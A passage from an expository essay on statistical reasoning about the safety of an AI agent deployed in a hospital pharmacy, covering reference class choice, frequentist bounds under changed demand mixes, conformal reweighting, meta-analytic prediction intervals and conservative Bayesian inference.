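The case Franklin calls unsolved, with two overlapping classes and no data on their overlap, is the subject of a formula that Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, derives from pairs. Take one member from each class and keep only the pairs in which both members had the same outcome. The case in question, paired with itself, is such a pair. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of these pairs in which both members failed is

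r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

If 60% of people in south-facing flats own a car and 40% of people on the third floor do, someone in a south-facing flat on the third floor has a 50% probability of owning one.

The observed rate in healthcare is zero, which would make the combined rate zero whatever the rate in the write-access class, so this calculation uses the expected rates, 25% and 10%. Both members of a pair fail 2.5% of the time and neither fails 67.5% of the time, so the combined rate is 2.5 / (2.5 + 67.5), or 3.6%. This is lower than the rate in either class and the 7% for all organisations.

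Pollock's formula for the same problem also takes into account the rate u in the population as a whole:

r₁r₂(1 − u) / (u(1 − r₁ − r₂) + r₁r₂)

With u at 7%, the result is 32.5%, about nine times as high. The two formulas agree only when u is one half. Thorn's formula treats any rate below 50% as evidence against an incident, so the 25% rate for write access lowers the estimate. In Pollock's formula, 25% raises the estimate because it is well above the general rate, which is surely the right direction here. Thorn replies that Pollock's general rate is a rate among all objects, and almost any property is so rare among them that the formula gives absurd results. For example, if half the members of each class have a property and only 1% of all objects do, the formula gives 99% for the overlap. Using the 40 organisations as the population avoids this problem, but then the developer has to choose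 another reference class.

Both formulas also count healthcare's clean record as separate evidence, although that record is largely due to read-only access. I would not rely on either figure for the pharmacy.

### Choosing a class like a statistical model

In court, each side wants the reference class that helps its case. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their background risk is low. The defendant's lawyers point out that she smokes. Neither side will propose a plainly irrelevant class, since the jury would reject it. The jury therefore has to choose between two plausible classes, and intuition is little help.

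Cheng's solution is to treat the choice of class as a choice between statistical models. Someone who draws a curve through scattered points can make it so simple that it misses the pattern or so complicated that it follows every accident in the data. A class that is too wide is like the simple curve, and one that is too narrow is like the complicated one. Statisticians have criteria for striking the balance. Cheng favours the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which is

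AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data and L is the probability it assigns to the observed data when they take their best-fitting values. A lower score is better.

The four ways of dividing the 40 organisations have these scores:

| Model | Rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all | 1 | 17.9 |
| Separate rates with and without write access | 2 | 14.0 |
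| Separate rates for healthcare and other sectors | 2 | 19.0 |
| Separate rates for all four combinations | 4 | 17.5 |

Dividing by write access scores clearly better, in agreement with Salmon's rule, and the pharmacy's estimated rate is again 20%. But if one of the two incidents had happened at an organisation with read-only access, dividing by write access would score 19.3 and a single rate for all organisations would have the better score, 17.9. The estimate for the pharmacy would then fall to 5%. The choice can therefore depend on a single incident, and AIC is an approximation meant for larger samples.

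Cheng claims only that his method lets a court tell which of two proposed reference classes is better, since nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything. That is enough when opponents have each proposed their best candidate, but a hospital that receives a developer's safety case usually sees only the class the developer chose.

Franklin thinks Cheng's approach is workable but doubts that its preference for simple models has a firm theoretical basis. Some statisticians require only that a curve be smooth, however many parameters it has, and they get much the same curves. Buchholz's objection is more serious for AI systems. When a case has many relevant features and the sample is small, a criterion such as AIC will discard features that matter, because the data can't support them all. The agent could easily have that many relevant features in its prompts, tools, permissions,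 users and documents.

### Classes based on causes of failure

A developer can also choose the class by asking how incidents happen. Correlations across 40 organisations are weak evidence, but engineers know quite a lot about how an agent can damage a record. An incident happens only when the agent makes a wrong change, nobody catches it in time, and someone acts on it. Properties that affect any of these steps belong in the definition of the class. The country where an organisation has its headquarters probably doesn't belong there, even if it correlates well with incidents.

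Suppose the incident reports show that the agent overwrote a record both times and that nobody checked the change. Four of the ten organisations with write access, let's suppose, required a member of staff to approve every change, and neither incident happened at those four. If the pharmacy will require approval too, its natural class is now those four organisations, which had no incidents. The upper bound the developer can claim from 0 of 4 is 53%, slightly higher than the 51% for all ten, even though the developer has found a good reason to expect fewer incidents.

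This happens because the developer can know that a factor matters without knowing how much. It can partly get around the problem by using a different class for each step. It could use all ten organisations with write access to estimate how often the agent makes a wrong change, if sector has no effect on that step, and the four that require approval to estimate how often staff miss a wrong change. It could then use pharmacies that have never used the agent to estimate the chance that a wrong dose harms a patient. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate based on more evidence than any single class contains. This works only if the developer measures each step under the conditions left by the previous ones. If pharmacists approve the agent's changes less carefully than they would a colleague's, figures from pharmacies without the agent will be misleading.

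People who agree that two deployments look alike may still disagree about causes. A hospital might insist that healthcare is special because its records use abbreviations that the agent misreads. The developer can test this claim on sample records before deployment. Franklin recommends that a committee of experts, or a lawyer in cross-examination, scrutinise any prior belief about which features matter. The hospital should scrutinise the developer's account of causes in the same way, since a plausible mechanism is easy to make up after an incident.

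### One prediction and many

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that the problem is much less serious for someone who makes many predictions. They begin with a single prediction, in a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. (Taken literally, the numbers settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, and there were only ten, so one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred. The puzzle needs slightly different numbers, but its point survives.)

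We can test a model that predicts the outcome for every member of a large population by comparing its average prediction on any sizeable class with the observed frequency there. A method called multicalibration adjusts a model until it passes this test, within a chosen margin, on every class in a list. Two models might both pass on every class checked so far and still disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert show that such a disagreement can't persist, because the cases on which the models disagree form a new class to check.

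For example, suppose a pharmacy already uses the agent, and one model predicts the agent's errors from the drug involved while another uses the length of the request. For 5,000 requests, the drug model predicts more errors than the length model, with an average of 4% compared with 1%. Staff check these requests and find 190 errors, or 3.8%. The length model's predictions are clearly too low, so its owner raises them by 2.8 percentage points for these requests. Each correction of this kind lowers the model's average squared error. Since that error can't fall below zero, the two models run out of large disagreements after a limited number of corrections. Roth and Tolbert calculate that if the models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence.

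The number of data points needed doesn't depend on how many features the models use, but it depends heavily on the margin. A margin of five percentage points is far too coarse for an agent that fails once in a thousand requests. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points and an initial squared error of 0.001, the same formula gives about three billion data points. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so fewer might be enough, but rare failures remain hard to predict even with a lot of data.

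The method doesn't help before the pharmacy has started using the agent. Suppose one model gives the pharmacy a 5% chance of an incident during the year and another gives 20%. Whether or not an incident occurs, the result will be compatible with both models. To compare them on deployments, the developer would need thousands of organisations, and it has 40. Requests from the earlier customers can't substitute for those organisations, because the guarantee covers cases drawn from the same population as the data, and the pharmacy's requests come from a different one. Roth and Tolbert say that their result does not solve the problem for individual predictions.

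Buchholz asks whether deep neural networks can avoid the trade-off between narrowness and reliability that ordinary statistical models face. An ordinary model that uses many features fits chance patterns in the data, while one that uses few misses things that matter. Large networks often seem to avoid this problem, since they can reproduce their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. One explanation is that the usual training procedure favours simple solutions and gives irrelevant features little or no weight. Buchholz concludes that such a network in effect finds a reference class that is very narrow yet contains only relevant distinctions.

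He limits the claim to data with many features and, in absolute terms, many observations, such as large collections of images. The training procedure must also find the best solution, and new cases must come from the same distribution as the training data. Even then, two equally accurate networks can disagree about the same individual. Roth and Tolbert say that training a model does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to finding groupings automatically. The claim hardly applies to the pharmacy, since a network trained on 40 deployments with two incidents could memorise all of them and learn nothing about the forty-first.

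### When the developer chooses the class

A developer that wants a low figure can choose from many reference classes. If it records ten yes-or-no properties of each customer, it can require a match with the pharmacy on any combination of them, which gives up to 1,024 classes. Most will be small, and small classes often contain no incidents by chance. A class of eight organisations picked at random from the 40 has a 64% chance of containing neither incident. With three such classes, the chance that at least one contains neither is 95%.

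The developer may be acting in good faith. "No serious incident in any healthcare organisation" is true, and a sales team may sincerely believe it is what a hospital most wants to hear. But the 31% bound for healthcare assumes that someone chose the class without looking at the results. If the developer picked healthcare because its record was clean, the method will give bounds below the true failure rate more than the stated 5% of the time.

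Naming the class in advance removes this error. The developer would write down, with a date, which customers it will count as similar to a hospital pharmacy and why, and then use only incidents from after that date. This is slow, because a year's record takes a year to collect. The developer could also still choose a class that makes its system look safe. If it expects its healthcare customers to stay on read-only access, it can name healthcare as the class and be fairly confident of a clean record.

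Reporting several classes is easier. A hospital that sees all four rows of the first table, together with the number of healthcare organisations that gave write access, can work out why the healthcare figure is so low. The hospital could also require a safety claim to hold in every class on an agreed list. The classes would then need a minimum size, because no claim could hold in the class with one organisation. With a minimum of eight, whether the claim holds depends on the write-access class, which has an observed rate of 20% and an upper bound of 51%.

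The remaining option is for a reviewer, rather than the developer, to choose the class. This comes closest to Cheng's courtroom, where the opposing side can propose a different class. The reviewer would need the properties and outcome of each of the 40 deployments, because totals for the developer's classes can't be regrouped. Customers may object to sharing those details. Reviewers also have their own interests, and a regulator that expects to be blamed for every incident will tend to choose the class with the highest incident rate.

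Choosing a class still takes judgement under all of these arrangements. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) argues that a judge or jury can use a statistic in court even though a witness chose the class behind it. The paper denies that using statistics this way requires believing that there is a uniquely correct class that can be found without judgement. Likewise, a hospital can use the developer's 20% figure if the developer explains why it grouped the pharmacy by write access and the hospital is free to disagree.

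## What a frequentist can claim when the conditions of use change

A developer needs judgement to choose a reference class, but it may still hope to calculate the rest without stating a prior. If it knows how the mix of demands will change in the new setting, it can adjust the bound it derived from a clean record. If it knows only that the new setting comes from the same population as the old ones, it can treat each setting as one observation.

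The bound of 0.1% from 3,000 failure-free demands assumes that the tests have the same profile as real use, that the runs are independent and that the testers detect every failure. A new setting changes the profile and can also make failures harder to detect. For example, someone who checks an agent's edits to insurance forms may not recognise a dangerous dose.

### Moving a clean record to a new mix of demands

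Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what happens to the bound when only the mix changes. They divide demands into classes that don't overlap. The system has passed nᵢ tests of class i without a failure, and class i will make up a share pᵢ of demands in the new setting. Its failure probability on that class, qᵢ, is unknown. The chance of a completely clean record is

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × …

As in the simple case, a frequentist excludes every combination of failure probabilities that would make this chance smaller than α. The bound is the highest overall failure probability, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, among the combinations that remain.

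This maximum has no simple general formula, so Bishop and Povyakalo use a slightly looser condition. Since (1 − q)^n is never greater than e^(−qn), every combination that remains also satisfies

q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget, which is about 3 at 95% confidence. Raising qᵢ by a small amount costs nᵢ times that amount and adds pᵢ times that amount to the overall failure probability. In the worst case, the whole budget therefore goes to the class with the most use per test, and the bound is at most

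max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If the mix of classes in use matches the mix in the tests, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class and the formula gives the usual 3/N. If the mix changes, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests. For example, the bound at most doubles if no class more than doubles its share.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes:

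| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

With the original mix, the bound is 0.1% at 95% confidence. In the new setting, class 3's share of demands is 51 times its share of the tests, so the formula gives a bound of 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%; the formula overstates it because the approximation is poor for a class with only six tests. Either way, changing a tenth of the demands raises the bound by a factor of at least 40.

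Another way to understand this is that most of the old tests no longer count. If the developer keeps all six tests of class 3 and discards tests from the other classes until the proportions match the new setting, it has about 59 tests left. Other researchers had already suggested discarding tests like this, and Bishop and Povyakalo gave the practice a formal justification. They also criticise a formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) × (p₁²/n₁ + p₂²/n₂ + …), because it can set the bound too low. Here it gives about 0.6%, when the true bound is 4.0%. (They print 0.2%, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α), but their criticism still holds.)

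With 300 extra clean tests of class 3, the neglected class, the bound for the new setting returns to 0.1%. But the developer may not know in advance which class will grow. After those extra tests, the worst ten-point rise would be in class 1 and would give a bound of 0.23%. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.22%, but their formula gives 0.23%.) With 300 extra clean tests of every class, 1,500 in total, the 0.1% bound holds whichever class grows by ten points. A developer that knows nothing about the new mix has to test each class as if it were going to make up all of the use, which takes about 3,000 clean tests per class.

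Suppose the pharmacy's developer has tested its agent on 10,000 sample requests, 100 of which asked it to change a dose, and the agent passed them all. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. If one request in five at the pharmacy is a dose change, the bound rises to 0.6%, and the developer needs another 1,900 clean tests of dose changes to bring it back to 0.03%.

All of this assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same. If doctors at one clinic enter doses in a form and the pharmacy's staff type them in abbreviations, a dose change may be harder for the agent to handle at the pharmacy. The developer can make typed, abbreviated dose changes a separate class, but it may then have no tests of that class.

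### Kinds of demand that nobody has tested

When nᵢ is zero, qᵢ drops out of the constraint, so the failure probability for that class can be as high as 1. Bishop and Povyakalo don't say so, but their constraint implies that an untested kind of demand adds its entire share of use to the bound. If it makes up 1% of use, the bound stays above 1% however much else the developer has tested. With failure-free tests of the other 99%, in the right proportions, the bound is about 1.1% after 3,000 tests and 1.0001% after three million.

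This may seem too pessimistic, since an agent that has handled 99 kinds of request without a failure will probably not fail every time on the hundredth. But that expectation depends on a belief about how performance on one kind of request relates to performance on another, and the method doesn't include one. The developer can add one by merging classes. If it counts dose changes as "changes to a number in a record", which it has already tested, there is no longer an untested class, and the bound falls without any new tests. Someone still has to decide whether the two kinds of request are similar enough to merge, which is the reference class problem again, applied to requests.

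Testing the new kind is usually better, because a few tests of it can lower the bound more than millions of tests of other kinds. If the developer has plenty of clean tests of everything else, five clean tests of a kind that makes up 1% of use lower the bound to about 0.45%, and thirty lower it to about 0.1%.

But the developer has to know that the new kind exists. For conventional software, Bishop and Povyakalo show that the classes can also be segments of code, so developers can look for segments that no test has run. This helps little with a large language model, where nearly every request runs through the same code. The developer could instead collect requests from the pharmacy's staff before connecting the agent to live records. If a random sample of 3,000 requests contains only kinds already tested, the developer can say with 95% confidence that untested kinds make up less than 0.1%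 of requests, and add 0.1 percentage points to its bound. Since each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, the combined confidence is only 90%. The sample may also become out of date once staff get used to the agent and start asking it for other things.

### Whole deployments as the sample

A developer can avoid having to list the kinds of demand by counting each deployment as a single observation. Suppose that all 40 organisations had gone a year without a serious incident, instead of 38 of them. If the organisations are independent random draws from one population, and s is the share of settings in that population that would have an incident in the first year, the bound solves

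(1 − s)^40 = 0.05

which gives s ≈ 7%. If the pharmacy is another draw from the same population, the bound already allows for any unfamiliar requests it brings, because the earlier organisations also brought requests that the agent hadn't seen before.

The disadvantage is that the sample is small. A bound of 1% needs 299 organisations with no failures, and a bound of 0.1% needs nearly 3,000. Counting requests instead of organisations would give a much lower bound, but it could be badly wrong. If the 40 organisations made 200,000 requests without a failure, and all the requests were independent draws from one profile, the bound would be 0.0015% per request. But if the agent fails on one request in ten in 7% of organisations and never fails in the others, a sample of 40 still has a 5.5% chance of including only organisations where it never fails. The average failure rate across the population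 would then be 0.7%, more than 400 times the bound from counting requests.

Developers rarely choose their customers at random, as the discussion of easy and hard settings showed. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) need only the weaker assumption that the settings are exchangeable. This means that the order of the settings makes no difference to their joint probability. If the pharmacy and the 40 earlier deployments are exchangeable, each of the 41 is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. The chance that the pharmacy's rate is higher than all the others is therefore at most 1 in 41, or 2.4%, however failure rates vary.

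The 2.4% is the chance, before anyone has seen any results, that the last deployment will do worse than all the earlier ones. It is easily mistaken for the chance of an incident at the pharmacy once 40 clean years are on record. If every setting had a 7% risk, few developers would see 40 clean years in a row, but those who did would still face a 7% risk in the next setting.

Duchi and colleagues use exchangeability to put margins of error around predictions. For each earlier environment, they find the margin that would have covered, say, 90% of its cases. They rank these margins and choose one near the top. For a new environment, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen margin covers at least 90% of the cases, even if the cases within an environment depend on one another in unknown ways. They tried the method on species classification and on measurements of brain chemicals from different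 electrodes. The margins could be wider than necessary, and a little data from the new environment helped to shrink them. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses the similar problem of making predictions for a new environment with only a few observations from it. A short trial in the pharmacy would produce such observations.

However, Duchi and colleagues show that no method can guarantee this coverage for each particular environment without further assumptions. The developer can tell the hospital that its method works for most new customers, but that guarantee still holds if pharmacies are the customers for which the method fails.

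### A range for the next setting

Minor errors, such as a misspelt name that staff have to correct, may be common enough for the developer to measure their rate in every organisation. The developer can then estimate how much the rates vary and use this to predict the rate in the next organisation.

Medical researchers do something similar when they combine studies of the same treatment or condition. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each study has its own true effect, and these effects usually follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The researchers estimate the mean as μ̂, with standard error SE, and estimate τ as τ̂. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, propose this 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new study:

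μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

Here t is the 97.5% point of a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. A confidence interval for the average uses only SE. As more studies accumulate, SE shrinks towards zero but τ does not, because τ measures real differences between the studies.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The confidence interval for the average deficit runs from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, so there is clearly a deficit on average. But the prediction interval runs from −0.01 to 0.74, so the population in a new study could have no deficit.

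The difference would matter even more for a developer with many customers. Suppose the typical rate of minor errors is 1% and about two thirds of organisations have rates between 0.5% and 2%. If the developer measures each organisation's rate accurately and works on a logarithmic scale, it gets these intervals:

| Organisations | 95% confidence interval for the typical rate | 95% prediction interval for a new organisation |
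|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% to 1.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 40 | 0.8% to 1.3% | 0.2% to 4.2% |
| 400 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.3% to 4.0% |

With 400 customers, the developer knows the typical error rate almost exactly but still can't rule out a rate of 4% at the pharmacy. A hospital that sees only the confidence interval could easily mistake it for a forecast of its own error rate.

The prediction interval depends heavily on the normal distribution. Without it, Higgins and colleagues can use only Chebyshev's inequality, which requires a range of 4.47 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and they consider this too wide to be practical. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t distribution here an ad hoc adjustment for not knowing τ exactly.

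Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested the available methods by simulation. A 95% prediction interval should contain 95% of true effects on average over many repetitions, but any single interval may contain more or fewer. With few studies, many intervals contain almost all the true effects, and some contain far fewer than 95%. The Higgins method also falls short of 95% on average with few studies, whereas a method based on repeated simulation averaged 95% with as few as three studies.

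For serious incidents, the developer has too little data to use any of these methods well. With two incidents in 40 organisations, it can't measure a separate rate for each organisation, so it can hardly estimate how much the rates vary between them.

Higgins and colleagues also doubt that studies are random draws from a population, since researchers design new studies in response to old ones and the population is imaginary. They think the Bayesian version has an advantage because it needs only a judgement that the effects are exchangeable. The frequentist version doesn't need a prior, but someone still has to decide that the new setting belongs with the others.

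### Reweighting the old record

If the old record contains failures, and the developer knows what kind of request led to each failure, it can recalculate the failure rate for a new mix of requests. It does this by importance weighting, which gives each old request a weight equal to its kind's share of requests in the new setting divided by that kind's share in the old one.

For example, suppose the old record has 900 lookups with 9 errors and 100 edits with 10 errors. The overall error rate is 1.9%. At the pharmacy, half the requests will be edits, so each edit gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each lookup gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted errors add up to 55 per 1,000 requests, so the estimated error rate for the pharmacy is 5.5%.

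The estimate is also less certain than one from 1,000 requests in the right proportions, because it depends mostly on 100 edits. A common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, gives an effective sample size of about 360. Reweighting can't help if there were no failures, because the estimate is zero whatever the weights, so the developer would need a bound like Bishop and Povyakalo's.

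In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) applied the same weights to conformal prediction, a way of putting reliable ranges around any model's predictions. Suppose an agent forecasts how many packs of a drug the pharmacy will use each week, and 99 past forecasts were not used to build it. If past and future forecasts are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 100 errors. There is therefore a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th smallest past error, which can serve as the margin around the next forecast. When the mix of drugs changes, the forecasts are no longer exchangeable, so Tibshirani and colleagues count each past error according to its weight.

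Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment 5,000 times with a target of 90% coverage. When the mix of cases stayed the same, ordinary conformal ranges covered 90.2% of new cases. When the researchers changed the mix, coverage fell to 82.2%, and reweighting raised it to 90.8%. Coverage with reweighting varied more between repetitions than it had without the change, because the effective sample was smaller.

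One of the two conditions for reweighting is that a given input leads to each outcome with the same probability in both settings. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes this part of the definition of covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. The condition can fail if a colleague reviews every edit at one organisation but nobody reviews them at the pharmacy. The same edit can then be harmless at the organisation and harmful at the pharmacy, and weights based on the type of request won't correct for that.

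The other condition is overlap, which means that every kind of input in the new setting must have some chance of appearing in the old one. A kind that never appeared there would need an infinite weight, so reweighting does not solve the problem of untested demands either.

Both conditions are hard to satisfy at once. The developer can make the first more plausible by describing each request in more detail, including the drug, the user, the tools and whether anyone checks the result. But with more detail, fewer old requests match the new ones, as also happens when a reference class is narrowed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same trade-off in studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Overlap becomes demanding if the ratio between the two groups must stay below some fixed limit. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional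 Covariates* (2017) shows that if a single feature follows a normal distribution in both groups, the limit can hold only if the two distributions are identical.

### How much the weights cost

Much of the work on reweighting in 2025 and 2026 concerns what it can guarantee with limited data. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees its stated miss rate only on average over all the samples a developer might have collected. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that about half of large samples give ranges that miss more often than the stated rate, even when the mix hasn't changed. He therefore derives bounds for the sample a developer actually has.

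In Pournaderi's example, a small group grows from 0.05% of cases to 1%, so its members need a weight of about 21. Bounds that depend on the largest weight effectively divide the sample size by 21, so a sample of 21,000 would count as 1,000 cases. Pournaderi shows that, for ranges allowed to miss 5% of cases, the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the highest weights matters most. That average is only 5.2, so the same sample would count as about 4,000 cases. This improvement would disappear for a strict safety claim. With a limit of 0.1%, the relevant average is over the 0.1% of new cases with the highest weights, which all belong to the small group, so the average is 21 again.

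These calculations treat the weights as known, but the developer has to estimate them from a sample of requests in the new setting, which can be the hardest part. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that can decline to answer. The operator wants to certify that, after the mix of questions changes, few of the answers are wrong and the system answers at least a certain share of questions. In 1,024 simulated cases, the method could issue a certificate in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both properties across all possible changes, however much data it has. When they tested the method on a real change, from one set of reading-comprehension questions to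 another about news articles, it did not issue a certificate.

For language models, the developer also has to decide how to compare prompts, since almost every prompt is unique. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) converts prompts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and uses the classifier's output to set the weights. A few weights can become enormous when the two sets of prompts are very different, so the method reduces the influence of extreme weights. *CORA* (2026) takes a simpler approach for agents that operate phone apps. It bases the weights on how often each app appears in the old and new settings, and keeps them between a minimum and a maximum. It claims to restore the full guarantee only if the assumptions of the weighting method hold.

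Limiting the weights makes the results more stable, but the reweighted sample then no longer quite matches the new setting. Pournaderi treats the limit as a compromise between these two effects and shows how to choose it before seeing any outcomes.

A developer may also be missing many of the outcomes. If the pharmacy's staff check only the changes that look suspicious, the errors they find aren't representative of all the agent's errors. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for missing outcomes and a changed mix together. On partly simulated intensive-care data, its estimates were closer to the true error rate than estimates from methods that corrected for only one. The paper mentions language models as a possible extension.

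A hospital might reasonably ask for a separate guarantee for each kind of request, because a good average can hide a bad result for dose changes. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how much data this takes when the setting does not change. A developer needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that an error rate is below 10% when it is really 5%. For fifty kinds of request at once, it needs 450 cases of each. If the true error rate is 9% instead, it needs 13,407 of each, or about 670,000 in total. A system that only narrowly meets its limit may therefore be almost impossible to certify.

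Reweighting can still give useful estimates of common errors when there are thousands of requests, but it helps very little with the 40 organisations. If the developer reweights them to represent healthcare organisations with write access, one organisation gets all the weight. The effective sample size is then one, and the upper bound on the risk of a serious incident is back at 95%.

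## What a Bayesian can claim from the record of earlier systems

A Bayesian can treat each organisation's failure rate as one draw from a population of rates. The developer then learns about that population from all its earlier deployments, which gives it a starting estimate for the pharmacy. The developer also needs a prior, and much of the research on safety-critical software is about how little information that prior can contain and still be useful.

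### Failure rates drawn from a common distribution

In a hierarchical model, each system or setting has its own failure rate, and all these rates come from a common distribution. Suppose the developer has measured minor error rates in many organisations, and they average 1%, with most between 0.1% and 2.8%. Before the pharmacy starts, the best estimate of its rate is 1%. Then the pharmacy makes 300 requests and its staff find 9 errors, a rate of 3%.

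If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the earlier organisations count as much as 200 pharmacy requests with 2 errors. The new estimate is (2 + 9) / (200 + 300), or 2.2%. If the earlier rates had been closer together, mostly between 0.6% and 1.5%, they would count as much as 2,000 requests with 20 errors, and the estimate would be 1.3%. The earlier organisations affect the estimate less as the pharmacy handles more requests.

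A reference class either includes a past case or excludes it. A hierarchical model instead gives past cases a weight that depends on how much they differ from one another. A developer with data from enough organisations can measure this variation.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, use a hierarchical model to examine a common sales argument: trust us to have built this system well, because we built similar ones before and they worked. Their model has three levels:

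- each system fails independently on each demand, with its own failure probability;
- that probability is a random draw from a distribution that describes the development process;
- the assessor has a prior for the unknown features of that distribution.

If a process is good, most of the systems it produces have failure rates close to zero, and if it is consistent, those rates are close to one another. Observing infinitely many systems forever would reveal the exact distribution of failure rates, but the next system's rate would still be a random draw from it.

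The reference class is in the second level. The assessor has to accept that the earlier systems and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and data about the earlier systems can't show that this is true of the new one. Zhao and colleagues call similarity the crucial issue and say that people usually have to argue for it informally. They think a company could argue for it convincingly if it built a line of products with the same team, the same methods and similar budgets and deadlines, because only chance differences in the process would then make one product better than another.

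An assessor would find this harder to believe for a broad class, such as all products of a certain size that follow a certain standard. With a little more effort, the assessor might discover that some companies have better records or had easier problems. The assessor might also have heard mostly about the successful products.

The model applies equally well to one product used in many environments, such as a safety component installed in many industrial plants. The pharmacy's agent is a product of this kind. The developer still has to decide whether the pharmacy's failure rate comes from the same distribution as the rates of all 40 organisations, or as those of only the ten with write access.

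### What clean records teach about a process

Zhao and colleagues ask how likely a system is to be perfect, meaning only that it will never fail. If a system can fail, 99% confidence of no failures in 10,000 demands requires a failure rate of about one in a million, and longer use requires an even lower rate. But an assessor who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be 99% confident of no failures in any number of demands.

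In their simplest example, a share θ of the systems from a process are perfect and all the others fail at the same known rate π. (They concede that knowing π is unrealistic.) The chance that k earlier systems each handle n demands without a failure is then

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)^n]^k

The assessor needs a prior for θ. Experts find it very hard to state a whole probability distribution, so Zhao and colleagues ask only for a partial statement that the assessor can defend, such as a 5% chance that θ is below 90%. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. Zhao and colleagues use the one that leaves the most doubt after accounting for the evidence, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference.

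If the assessor states only 95% confidence that θ is at least 90%, then in the worst case the record teaches them nothing. The worst prior puts 5% of its probability just below 90% and the rest at exactly 90%. A clean record is almost equally likely under both values, so the doubt stays at 5% however many clean systems the assessor sees.

This changes if the assessor also states that there is a 10% chance that θ is below 99%. The chance of ten perfect systems in a row is about 90% if θ is 99%, but only about 35% if θ is 90%, so ten clean records now count as evidence. The table shows how they affect the original 5% doubt.

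| Failure rate of imperfect systems | Earlier systems | Clean demands on each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

In the first three rows, adding systems helps far more than adding demands. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has almost no chance of handling 10,000 without a failure, so the assessor can already be nearly certain that all ten systems are perfect. Another 990,000 demands on each would add almost nothing. The assessor still doesn't know how often the process produces perfect systems, because ten systems are a small sample.

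In the last four rows, by contrast, more demands per system help, because an imperfect system that fails once in a million demands will usually get through 10,000 without a failure. The number of systems therefore matters more than the number of demands only once each system has run long enough to reveal its faults.

These results are also less reassuring than they look. With a doubt of 0.05%, the assessor is almost certain that at least 90% of systems from the process are perfect, but that still allows a 10% chance that the next one is not. Doubt about the stronger claim, that at least 99% are perfect, falls only from 10% to 7.1% after ten systems and to 5.3% after fifty. Few companies have built fifty similar safety-critical systems, although one product may well have run in fifty environments.

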